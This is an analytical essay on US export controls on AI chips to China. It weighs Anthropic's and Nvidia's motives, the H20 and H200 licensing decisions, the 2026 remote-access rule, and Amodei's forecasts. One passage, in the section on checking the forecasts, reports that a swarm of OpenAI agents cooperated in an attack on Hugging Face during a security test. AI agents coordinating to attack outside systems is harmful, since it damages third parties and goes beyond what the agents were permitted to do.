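Amodei's strongest evidence against the charge of self-interest was that Anthropic had turned away customers. He wrote that it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, "forgoing significant short-term revenue". OpenAI had stayed out of the Chinese market too, but Anthropic's restriction also covered Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere.

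A company thinking only of its next quarter would not refuse Chinese-owned customers. But Amodei gave no figure, so a reader of the statement cannot tell how large the sacrifice was, and the words "short-term" do not rule out a longer-term gain. Those customers could have used Claude's answers to train competing models, and refusing them pleased the members of Congress whose support Anthropic wanted.

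Anthropic's relations with the administration are better evidence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million, and the administration allowed H20 sales to resume. Three months later, Amodei still wrote that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves". If Anthropic had been worried only about its government business, it would have had good reason to drop the subject.

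Anthropic had also asked for export restrictions on some model weights, which would have applied to its own products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. The order applied even to some people inside the United States, and Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled the company out. Anthropic had spent more than a year arguing for a strong export-control system, but it can hardly have wanted its own models restricted in this way.

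Anthropic relies on Nvidia's chips as well as Amazon's and Google's, so it was publicly quarrelling with a supplier while chips were scarce. In November 2025, six months after the "tall tales" statement, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The investment gave Nvidia a reason to want Anthropic to succeed and Anthropic a reason to avoid offending Nvidia, but Anthropic kept arguing for tighter controls in 2026.

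The claim that Anthropic's leaders support controls because controls make them money leaves out several decisions that cost them money or put it at risk. Those decisions don't prove that the leaders were disinterested.

### Nvidia's stake in China

Nvidia had much more money at stake than Anthropic in 2025. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s before the April ban, while Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of the year. Huang was open about what he wanted, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American chipmakers were losing China and that, if the diffusion rule took effect unchanged, "we will be forced to similarly retreat from the rest of the world".

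Huang lobbied for sales to China throughout the year. On one day in December 2025, he met both President Trump and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). One senator said afterwards that he did not blame Huang for having an interest, but that anyone looking for "objective advice" on selling to China should look elsewhere (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). At the hearing a year later, Warren accused him of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026).

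A financial interest is not enough reason to dismiss either Anthropic's case for controls or Nvidia's case against them, though it would count more heavily against Nvidia's. Nvidia's warning that lost sales would help Huawei is serious, and independent analysts have made it too.

### What a motive can show

Someone's financial interest in a policy is a reason to be careful about claims you have to take on their word, but it doesn't affect whether their arguments are valid or whether facts you can check elsewhere are true. Anthropic's and Nvidia's public statements mix both kinds of claim.

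A speaker's motive matters most when nobody else has the speaker's information. In May 2025 Nvidia knew far more than the public about who was buying its chips, so people had to trust Huang when he said there was no sign of diversion, and that trust turned out to be misplaced. His admission in December 2026 deserves more weight than the earlier denial because it hurt his company.

Interests also affect what companies choose to talk about. Nvidia replied to the claim that chips were smuggled with live lobsters but ignored the $390 million case. Anthropic stressed the danger of data centres moving abroad. Commercial interest seems most likely to have shaped its case on this point, because the evidence was weakest and the benefit to Anthropic clearest.

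| Claim | Who made it | How an outsider can check it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers are moving AI chips to China on a large scale | Anthropic | Indictments, import records, inspections | Well supported, though prosecutors have yet to prove the biggest allegations |
| There is no evidence of diversion | Nvidia | The same records | Huang has abandoned it |
| Huawei's chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's | Anthropic | Published specifications, what buyers do | Supported, with doubts about how long it will last |
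| Controls leave more chips for American labs | Anthropic's critics, and in part Anthropic | Prices and delivery times | Plausible, but hard to measure |
| Barring Chinese-owned customers cost significant revenue | Amodei | Anthropic's accounts | He gave no figure in his statement |
| Powerful AI could arrive by 2027 | Anthropic | Events | One year left |

Some sources for the third claim do not sell AI models. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. He supports controls, so he is not neutral, but he relied on published specifications and product plans that a sceptic can look up.

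The last claim is the hardest to assess. Anthropic's case for acting quickly rested on its forecast, and the company had unreleased models that officials could not see. It also gained from a sense of urgency, which brings attention and investment as well as chip controls. Even an honest forecaster in that position will be tempted to stress the early end of the range. Officials who doubted the date could have asked Anthropic for the evidence behind it.

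## The H20 and H200 decisions and the 2026 rule on remote access

Officials could act on Anthropic's requests without accepting its forecast. The request to ban the H20 is the easiest to track because it concerned one product and had a yes-or-no answer. In his DeepSeek essay of January 2025, Amodei wrote that H20s "are still allowed, although I think they should be banned". The Trump administration required licences for the chip in April and let sales resume in July. In December it agreed to let China buy the much more powerful H200.

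### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia disclosed the April decision in a stock-market filing and reported that officials were worried the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern behind several earlier controls. Amodei had the broader aim of limiting the total number of chips China could buy. The official reason is therefore not evidence that the idea came from his essay, although agencies tend to choose reasons that fit their existing rules.

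Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the July reversal on CNBC. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal in which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, about a week after the reversal. Anthropic responded the same day and welcomed most of the plan, including faster permits for data centres and power plants. It quoted the plan's statement that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", and asked the administration to apply that principle to the H20.

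Anthropic's technical case was more developed than Amodei's remark in January. The newest reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute on each question, so inference had become another way to increase capability. A chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads from memory, limits how fast it can run inference, because it has to read the weights the model is using for every token it writes. If those weights are 40 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second, roughly the H20's speed, can read them 100 times a second, so one user gets at most about 100 tokens a second. With half the bandwidth the limit is 50, however fast the processor is.

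Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But it argued that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, and that Huawei could not make enough chips. On this view, Lutnick's ranking of the H20 as fourth-best and BIS's processing score both measured the wrong thing.

### The H200

Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that AI needs energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lagged only in compute (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

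Chhabra praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's newest generation, out of China. He urged it to resist pressure to sell H200-class chips "manufactured by any company", including Nvidia's competitors. He compared loosening the controls to admitting China to the World Trade Organization, which he regarded as a strategic mistake by the Clinton administration.

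Six days later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take a 25 per cent cut. He said the sales would support American jobs and keep the US lead in AI, and that Blackwell and later chips would stay off limits. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of the degraded H20, but Trump complained that Joe Biden's rules had made companies build degraded products that nobody wanted.

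The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 on BIS's measure. The administration approved the H200 eight months after it restricted the H20, and it has published no explanation of what changed in its security assessment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China. The rule also requires exporters to meet conditions on American supply, factory capacity, customers' security and independent testing. The administration collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, which avoids the legal ban on charging a fee to consider a licence.

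The supply conditions address Senator Warren's objection about American companies waiting for chips, but not Anthropic's main concern. Even if every American buyer is fully supplied, a sale can still give a Chinese lab the compute it lacks.

### Why sell?

Lutnick's main argument was that sales would keep China dependent. Chinese developers who built on Nvidia's chips and software would have less reason to invest in Huawei's, and Washington would keep the power to cut them off. Anthropic replied in July that selling chips would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its goal of self-reliance. Chhabra told the senators that the only addiction Beijing would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He expected China to buy American chips only until it could make its own, and said the same had happened in 5G, where American and allied companies filled gaps in China's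 industry until China could crowd them out.

Beijing's continued pressure on companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips supports his argument, though it also makes the sales less dangerous than Anthropic feared. China's dependence on the chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply, and collecting a quarter of the proceeds gives it a reason to keep the sales going.

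Whether Nvidia's sales in China hold back Huawei depends on what limits Huawei. If Huawei has spare factory capacity, every Nvidia chip sold in China may take an order away from it. Anthropic argued that Huawei was limited by production, in which case it sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Chhabra said American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were produced in quantities larger by "two orders of magnitude", citing testimony by Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler.

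Combined, Chhabra's figures would put China's output at about a quarter of one per cent of America's. Anthropic later cited an estimate that Huawei alone would produce 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, a share 16 times as large. Growth in Huawei's production could explain some of the difference, but Chhabra's figures were probably too favourable to his case. Even at 4 per cent, Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in the Chinese market. The argument for selling is stronger over a decade, because Huawei would have time to expand in a protected market.

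Revenue from China is the easiest benefit to measure, and it matters least when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere, Chinese orders change who gets them but add little to its total sales. They add more once supply catches up with demand. Nvidia can then spend some of the extra money on better chips, which also helps American AI companies. Neither Anthropic's July statement nor Chhabra's testimony covers this in detail, though Chhabra warned against "short-termism".

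### Davos and "The Adolescence of Technology"

"I think this is crazy," Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos, five days after BIS published the H200 rule. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) also quotes him saying the sales had "incredible national security implications".

The comparison to nuclear weapons shows how seriously Amodei took the decision, but it fits chips poorly. A single H200 changes almost nothing about what a country can do, unlike a single nuclear weapon, and the effect of a hundred thousand depends on how many other chips China has. Amodei's own case had always been about quantity. Elsewhere in the interview, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), he made a better argument, that the United States was "many years ahead" in making chips, so China could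 not easily make equivalent ones itself. At another Davos session, according to Analytics India Magazine, he also questioned the idea that exports spread American influence by building American technology into other countries' systems.

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" the same month. The essay deals mostly with the dangers of powerful AI, including its use by authoritarian governments. He called chips and the tools to make them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and said blocking their sale to China was "a simple but extremely effective measure" and possibly the most important single step available. He also opposed selling China data centres.

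The word "simple" doesn't fit the previous three years well, when Nvidia twice redesigned its chips to stay legal, smugglers moved servers worth billions of dollars, and Chinese companies rented chips they could not import. The word fits the H200 decision better, because officials could have stopped those sales by leaving the rule as it was.

In January 2025, Amodei was writing for officials who had not yet decided. A year later they had decided against him, and he turned to Congress. In an interview with Axios, he urged lawmakers to use the American lead in chipmaking to cut off authoritarian governments, saying, "We really can cut off the supply chain" (quoted in Mishra, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*).

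### Congress tries to take part

Congress had left the H20 and H200 decisions to the executive. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced, would let Congress review and block export licences for advanced AI chips, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a large majority in January 2026.

The bill would matter most in cases like the H200, where a president approves a sale that many members of his own party dislike. It would not affect chips that Chinese companies rent abroad unless the rules required an export licence for those. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a separate bill in 2025 to extend the controls to remote access. He told Congress that the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

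The House had passed Lawler's bill by mid-November 2026. Senators were considering other proposals, including congressional review of chip licences, a requirement that the Commerce Department track AI chips, and pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Amodei and Pottinger had asked for tracking in January 2025, and Chhabra had asked for tougher allied controls on equipment.

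### Who wrote the remote access rule

By late August 2026, after the scandal over Megaspeed, the Trump administration was working on its own rule on remote access, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*.

In the second week of November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the cabinet began arguing in public about why Megaspeed could still buy chips. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room. Bessent then said on television that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed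 'for months'* that only Commerce could impose them.

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing the rule that week and that publishing it could help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclaimer from the agency that will have to enforce it.

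Both accounts can be true, since Commerce staff may have drafted much of the text over the autumn before Treasury and the council took control of the final version. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup". Citing press reports, it adds that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November.

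The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical exports by renting the same chips in third countries, but its timing had more to do with the scandal. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi Jinping.

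### What the rule does

The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count too, because the test is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies when an operator starts serving such customers with chips it already has.

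BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. The cluster of 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 would be at 2.7 times the threshold. Operators already above the threshold must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. The chips would be little use for training one large model, but they could support a good deal of inference, the kind of work that made Anthropic concerned about the H20.

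BIS also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the bureau skipped the usual period for public comment before issuing the rule. Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027. They are likely to challenge the threshold, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

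John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That was true of Blackwell, but the H200 policy remained in place. Bessent went further and said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (quoted in Inquisitr, *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*, 2026). The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is above the H100 on the measure that matters for inference.

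As a result, a Chinese company can apply to own H200s at home, while a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent it a similar number of chips. The opposite would make more sense for security, since an American supplier can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot take back one it has sold. Rhodium Group considers a version of this in which American cloud companies would provide China's remote access. It also estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences would together double the American compute lead in 2027. It thinks an inconsistent mix of the two approaches is more likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

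### Requests and outcomes

The table covers the main requests on exports. Evidence of a link between a text and a policy would be an official citing the text, its wording reappearing in a rule, or a documented role in drafting. A match in substance is weaker evidence, because several groups usually wanted the same thing.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome | Date of outcome | Sign of a link beyond timing |
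|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on chip exports | Altman, July 2024 | BIS issued the diffusion rule, then declined to enforce it | January and May 2025 | None |
| Block or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking tools | Amodei, October 2024 | BIS tightened controls on memory and tools, then loosened those on chips | December 2024, January 2026 | None |
| Security conditions for data centres in third countries | Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | The diffusion rule had them but BIS never enforced it; the remote access rule restores some | January 2025, November 2026 | Close match in substance, but a draft of the first rule predates the op-ed |
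| Track exports of AI hardware | Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | Senators proposed it | Pending in November 2026 | None |
| Ban the H20 | Amodei, January 2025; Anthropic, March 2025 | The government required licences, then let sales resume | April and July 2025 | None; officials gave a different reason |
| End national caps on chips | OpenAI, March 2025 | BIS declined to enforce the caps | May 2025 | BIS repeated criticisms common across the industry |
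| Agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling | Anthropic, March 2025 | BIS required licences for five countries instead | November 2026 | None |
| Keep the diffusion rule and lower its limit for small orders | Anthropic, April 2025 | Refused | May 2025 | None |
| Restore the H20 controls | Anthropic, July 2025 | Refused; BIS moved to case-by-case review | January 2026 | None |
| No sales of H200-class chips | Chhabra, December 2025 | Refused | December 2025 | None |
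| Close remote access to compute | Anthropic, April 2025; Chhabra, December 2025 | Largely granted | November 2026 | None; Lawler's bill and the Megaspeed scandal are likelier causes |
| Stronger allied controls on chipmaking tools | Chhabra, December 2025 | Senators proposed it | Pending in November 2026 | None |

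## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios paper and the 2026–2027 forecast

Anthropic made its fullest argument for closing the remaining gaps in the controls in *2028*, a paper it published on 14 May 2026, six months before the remote access rule. In it Anthropic describes two versions of the year 2028, by which it expects "transformative AI systems to have arrived". The term means much the same as what Amodei calls powerful AI, since the company ties it to the same "country of geniuses". By the time the paper came out, readers could also check the forecasts Amodei had made in 2024 and 2025 against events.

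### Two versions of 2028

In the scenario Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Washington has funded serious enforcement, and smugglers and Chinese companies renting chips abroad face persistent obstacles. When an American lab releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell mostly to a narrow group of autocracies.

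In the scenario Anthropic fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Chinese companies serve their home market with American chips bought under licence, smuggled or rented, which leaves Huawei's chips free for export. Cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. China's economy and armed forces also adopt AI faster, which makes up for slightly weaker models.

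Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were "at least several months ahead" in May 2026. The bad scenario is therefore roughly that situation continued for two years. It is worrying because of what Anthropic thinks a gap of a few months would mean once models are far more powerful. Anthropic also warns in the introduction that Chinese companies might overtake America, which the scenario never describes.

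Anthropic's 2028 scenarios paper allows for a middle case that Amodei's DeepSeek essay left out. China gets powerful AI in both scenarios, which differ in how long after the United States that happens.

Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, although a year earlier it had said the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". A contest without a finish line seems at odds with a lead that the United States can "lock in". Anthropic's explanation is that labs with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that this advantage should compound as AI does more of the research itself.

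Anthropic ranks model quality first among four fronts of the competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval. It concedes that a country with weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster, which brings it closer to Jeffrey Ding's view that the spread of a technology matters most. But it expects a government to deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years", which Ding's history of earlier technologies contradicts.

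### Distillation, rented chips and three requests

*2028* gives two reasons why Chinese models are so close to American ones even though China has so few chips. The first is distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models, and of using those models as tools in their own research. In January 2025, Amodei had taken no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The second reason is that Chinese companies have used chips that China was not supposed to have. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in South-East Asian data centres.

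It made three requests:

- Washington should close the gaps that let in smuggled chips, rented chips and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- Congress should make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government should help American labs share information about them.
- The administration should keep promoting exports of American AI, so that other countries build on American hardware and models before Chinese ones reach them.

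The last request is the most surprising, because Anthropic had defended national caps on chip exports in April 2025 and *2028* does not ask for them. Anthropic's position now seems closer to that of Altman, who had told the Senate he preferred "winning diffusion". The two positions are compatible if foreign buyers accept strict security conditions.

Alex Shultz, who writes the technology newsletter Hard Reset, calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a security threat (Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). It is a commercial concern for a company whose product others are copying, but it also matters for chip policy, because a lab that can copy a model's abilities needs fewer chips to match them. Anthropic adds that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls would hinder copying too.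 It gives no estimate of how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and without one nobody can say how large a lead chip controls alone would produce.

By July the Trump administration had taken up the complaint, calling industrial-scale distillation "adversarial" and threatening sanctions, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for pushing the administration towards closed ones. Amodei replied that people had misunderstood him and that his objection was to selling chips to China.

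### What a wider compute gap would buy

Anthropic does not show how its measures would turn several months into 12 to 24. A rough calculation is possible with Janet Egan's eight-month halving time for the compute that a given ability needs. If one country has *g* times as much compute as another and they are equal in everything else, the second country reaches the same ability after:

lag in months = 8 × log₂(*g*)

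A sixfold gap would put China about 21 months behind. The real lag is much shorter, so the formula overestimates it, but it still suggests that each doubling of the compute gap adds eight months. If China is now four to six months behind, doubling the gap would put it 12 to 14 months behind, at the bottom of Anthropic's range. Reaching 24 months through chips alone would take a gap about five times as wide as today's. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, each doubling adds only six months.

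How wide the compute gap is depends on what people count:

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of company plans, cited by Anthropic | Nvidia's yearly output and Huawei's, by processing score | 25x in 2026, 50x in 2027 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute available to the United States and to China's AI sector, if Washington tightens controls | About 11x |
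| Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* | American and Chinese compute, as a starting assumption | 10x |
| Rhodium Group, lenient policy | Chips installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese companies | 7x at its peak in 2027 |
| Rhodium Group, strict policy | The same | 12x in 2027 |

The 25x and 50x figures are the reciprocals of Anthropic's 4 and 2 per cent. They are useful for judging whether Huawei can replace Nvidia, but they overstate the difference between what American and Chinese labs can use. They leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent, as well as chips from other Chinese chipmakers. On the American side, they leave out Google's and Amazon's chips. They also use the processing score, which does not account for memory.

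Rhodium's figures are more relevant to the models. It estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences would double the 2027 gap, from 6x to 12x. This fits Erich Grunewald's view that almost half of China's AI compute is smuggled or rented, since halving China's compute would double the gap. Anthropic's 11x is close to Rhodium's 12x, and both are projections that depend on similar conditions, not estimates of the current gap.

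By 2030 the result depends just as much on Chinese factories:

| Compute gap in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient policy, with remote access through American cloud companies | 5x | 3x |
| Strict policy | 17x | 5x |

The strict policy leaves the United States further ahead whether Chinese chip production grows slowly or quickly. By the eight-month rule, it adds about 14 months to the U.S. lead if production grows slowly and six months if it grows quickly. Jensen Huang objects that the growth rate depends on the policy, because controls push China to build its own chips. If strict controls caused the quick growth and lenient ones the slow growth, both policies would end at 5x in 2030, and Washington would have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead by then. Strict controls would still have produced a wider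 lead in 2027, when Anthropic thinks a lead matters most.

Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway. Those dates show that Beijing already wanted self-reliance, but not that it would have put as much effort into it without the controls.

In early 2025, Amodei said that a lead of more than two years was not feasible. Yet in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War, a larger gap than his earlier estimate allowed.

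### Whether the date moved

A company that expects powerful AI to have "arrived" in 2028 may still expect it in 2027, so the paper alone does not show a delay. Amodei's June essay, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered on 10 June, is more informative. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer".

| Date of the forecast | Wording | Implied arrival |
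|---|---|---|
| January 2025, op-ed | "By 2027", likely | 2027 at the latest |
| January 2025, DeepSeek essay | Most likely 2026–2027 | January 2026 to December 2027 |
| April 2025, comment to the Commerce Department | "Could be only 18-36 months away" | October 2026 to April 2028 |
| May 2026, *2028* | To "have arrived" in 2028 | By 2028 |
| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Likely after "a year or two" more of scaling | June 2027 to June 2028 |

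The middle of the forecast range slipped by nearly a year in about sixteen months, from the end of 2026 in the DeepSeek essay to the end of 2027 in June 2026. This gives some force to Ding's joke about a technology that is always two years away. Measured from the company's April 2025 comment, however, the slip is only four or five months in more than a year, and the forecasts are worded so loosely that a few months mean little. The early dates have passed, though. In March 2025 Amodei expected powerful AI "as early as next year", as Jones reported, and with under four weeks of 2026 left he has not announced that it has arrived.

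Amodei's estimate of when a lead matters most has moved less. In early 2025 he expected that period to end by 2030, and in September 2026 he put it at the "next 3-5 years", which would end between 2029 and 2031. He had expected China to need until at least 2035 to catch up in chips, so his case for controls still holds with a delay of this size.

### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
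|---|---|
| AI surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields of science and engineering | True of mathematics, unproven for most fields, one year left |
| AI completes tasks that take people months or years | True of mathematics, partly true of software |
| AI helps to build better AI | Happening, with its effect in dispute |
| Several American companies have tens of billions of dollars and millions of chips | Clearly true of the money, probably true of the chips |
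| Only well-enforced controls keep millions of chips from China | Not properly tested, because enforcement was weak |
| Few companies keep up once training costs rise | Wrong so far |

The forecast has done best in mathematics. The LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, so AI has already met the op-ed's "by 2027" forecast in this field.

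However, Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed covered far more than mathematics, giving "designing new weapons or curing diseases" as examples of what such a system could do. In September 2026 Amodei still wrote only that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, but biologists have to wait for experiments, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about medicine than it first appears.

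Anthropic's example for long tasks comes from software. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average for 2025, which was well over a year's work at the old rate. But the work consisted of many small jobs and involved people, while the op-ed described an AI that finishes one large task on its own.

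Amodei's definition of powerful AI also included copies that could cooperate like human colleagues. Agents cooperated in an unwanted way in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective".

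**AI in AI research.** The claim that matters most for a lasting lead is that AI will speed up its own development. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it relied on its own models to rate the work. A guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, says there is empirical support for progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up capabilities. Rhodium's analysts think AI that builds its successors without people is not yet possible but may be close. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei had expected AI to speed up its own development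 less than many people imagined, so the effect may be proving larger than he expected.

His claim that American companies would have tens of billions of dollars has held up. Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. At roughly $23,500 each, the price Anthropic gave for an H100 in 2025, that would buy more than three million chips if the company spent nothing on buildings, networking or electricity. This makes "millions of chips" believable but doesn't show that each leading company has them.

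The forecast about China is the hardest to judge, because Amodei made it conditional on good enforcement. Chips reached China both legally and illegally, but Rhodium estimates that China still has only about a sixth as much compute as the United States. Amodei could take this as proof that the controls work or that they leak. Anthropic argues both in *2028*, calling the controls "incredibly successful" and their evasion an "open secret".

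### Who kept up

Amodei had predicted in the DeepSeek essay that the period when many companies could build good reasoning models would end quickly as training costs rose. In early 2025 he counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier, according to ChinaTalk. He also thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated".

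China now has several such companies. Zhipu produced GLM-5 on domestic chips earlier in 2026, and in July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ChinaTechNews describes as ranking above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those include older and smaller models, and K3 was not ahead of the best. But Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up, and Moonshot let anyone download K3's weights. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka it led all open-weight models on one independent index at the start of December. Shultz, meanwhile, doubted whether the frontier models of Meta, an American company with enormous resources, mattered much.

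*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in mid-July Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Two months earlier, Anthropic had argued that the gap in compute was widening. Both claims can be true, since a lab that copies a better model gets more from each chip. Together they mean that a widening compute gap has not yet produced a widening gap in models.

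Amodei had said in 2025 that DeepSeek would stay near the frontier only if it could get many more chips. Chinese labs did get more, by several routes. His prediction about the number of companies therefore failed partly because the export controls he wanted did not stop them, although he had presented rising costs alone as a strong enough barrier. The American lead may also be larger than the gap between released models, since Anthropic and its rivals keep their strongest systems private for a time.

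### Controls as the price of slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei used export controls to support a very different proposal. He called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two spent learning to keep AI systems under control could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

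Amodei wrote, in a passage Shultz quotes, that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, because otherwise "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". A lead of several months is too short to allow a delay of a year or two, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had asked for in May would be enough.

In early 2025, Dario Amodei had presented time for safety work as one of several benefits of a US lead in AI. In 2026, he treated that lead as all the time available for caution, so chip controls also became a way to secure it. He asked Washington to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation. He believed these steps would "widen America's lead significantly", as quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

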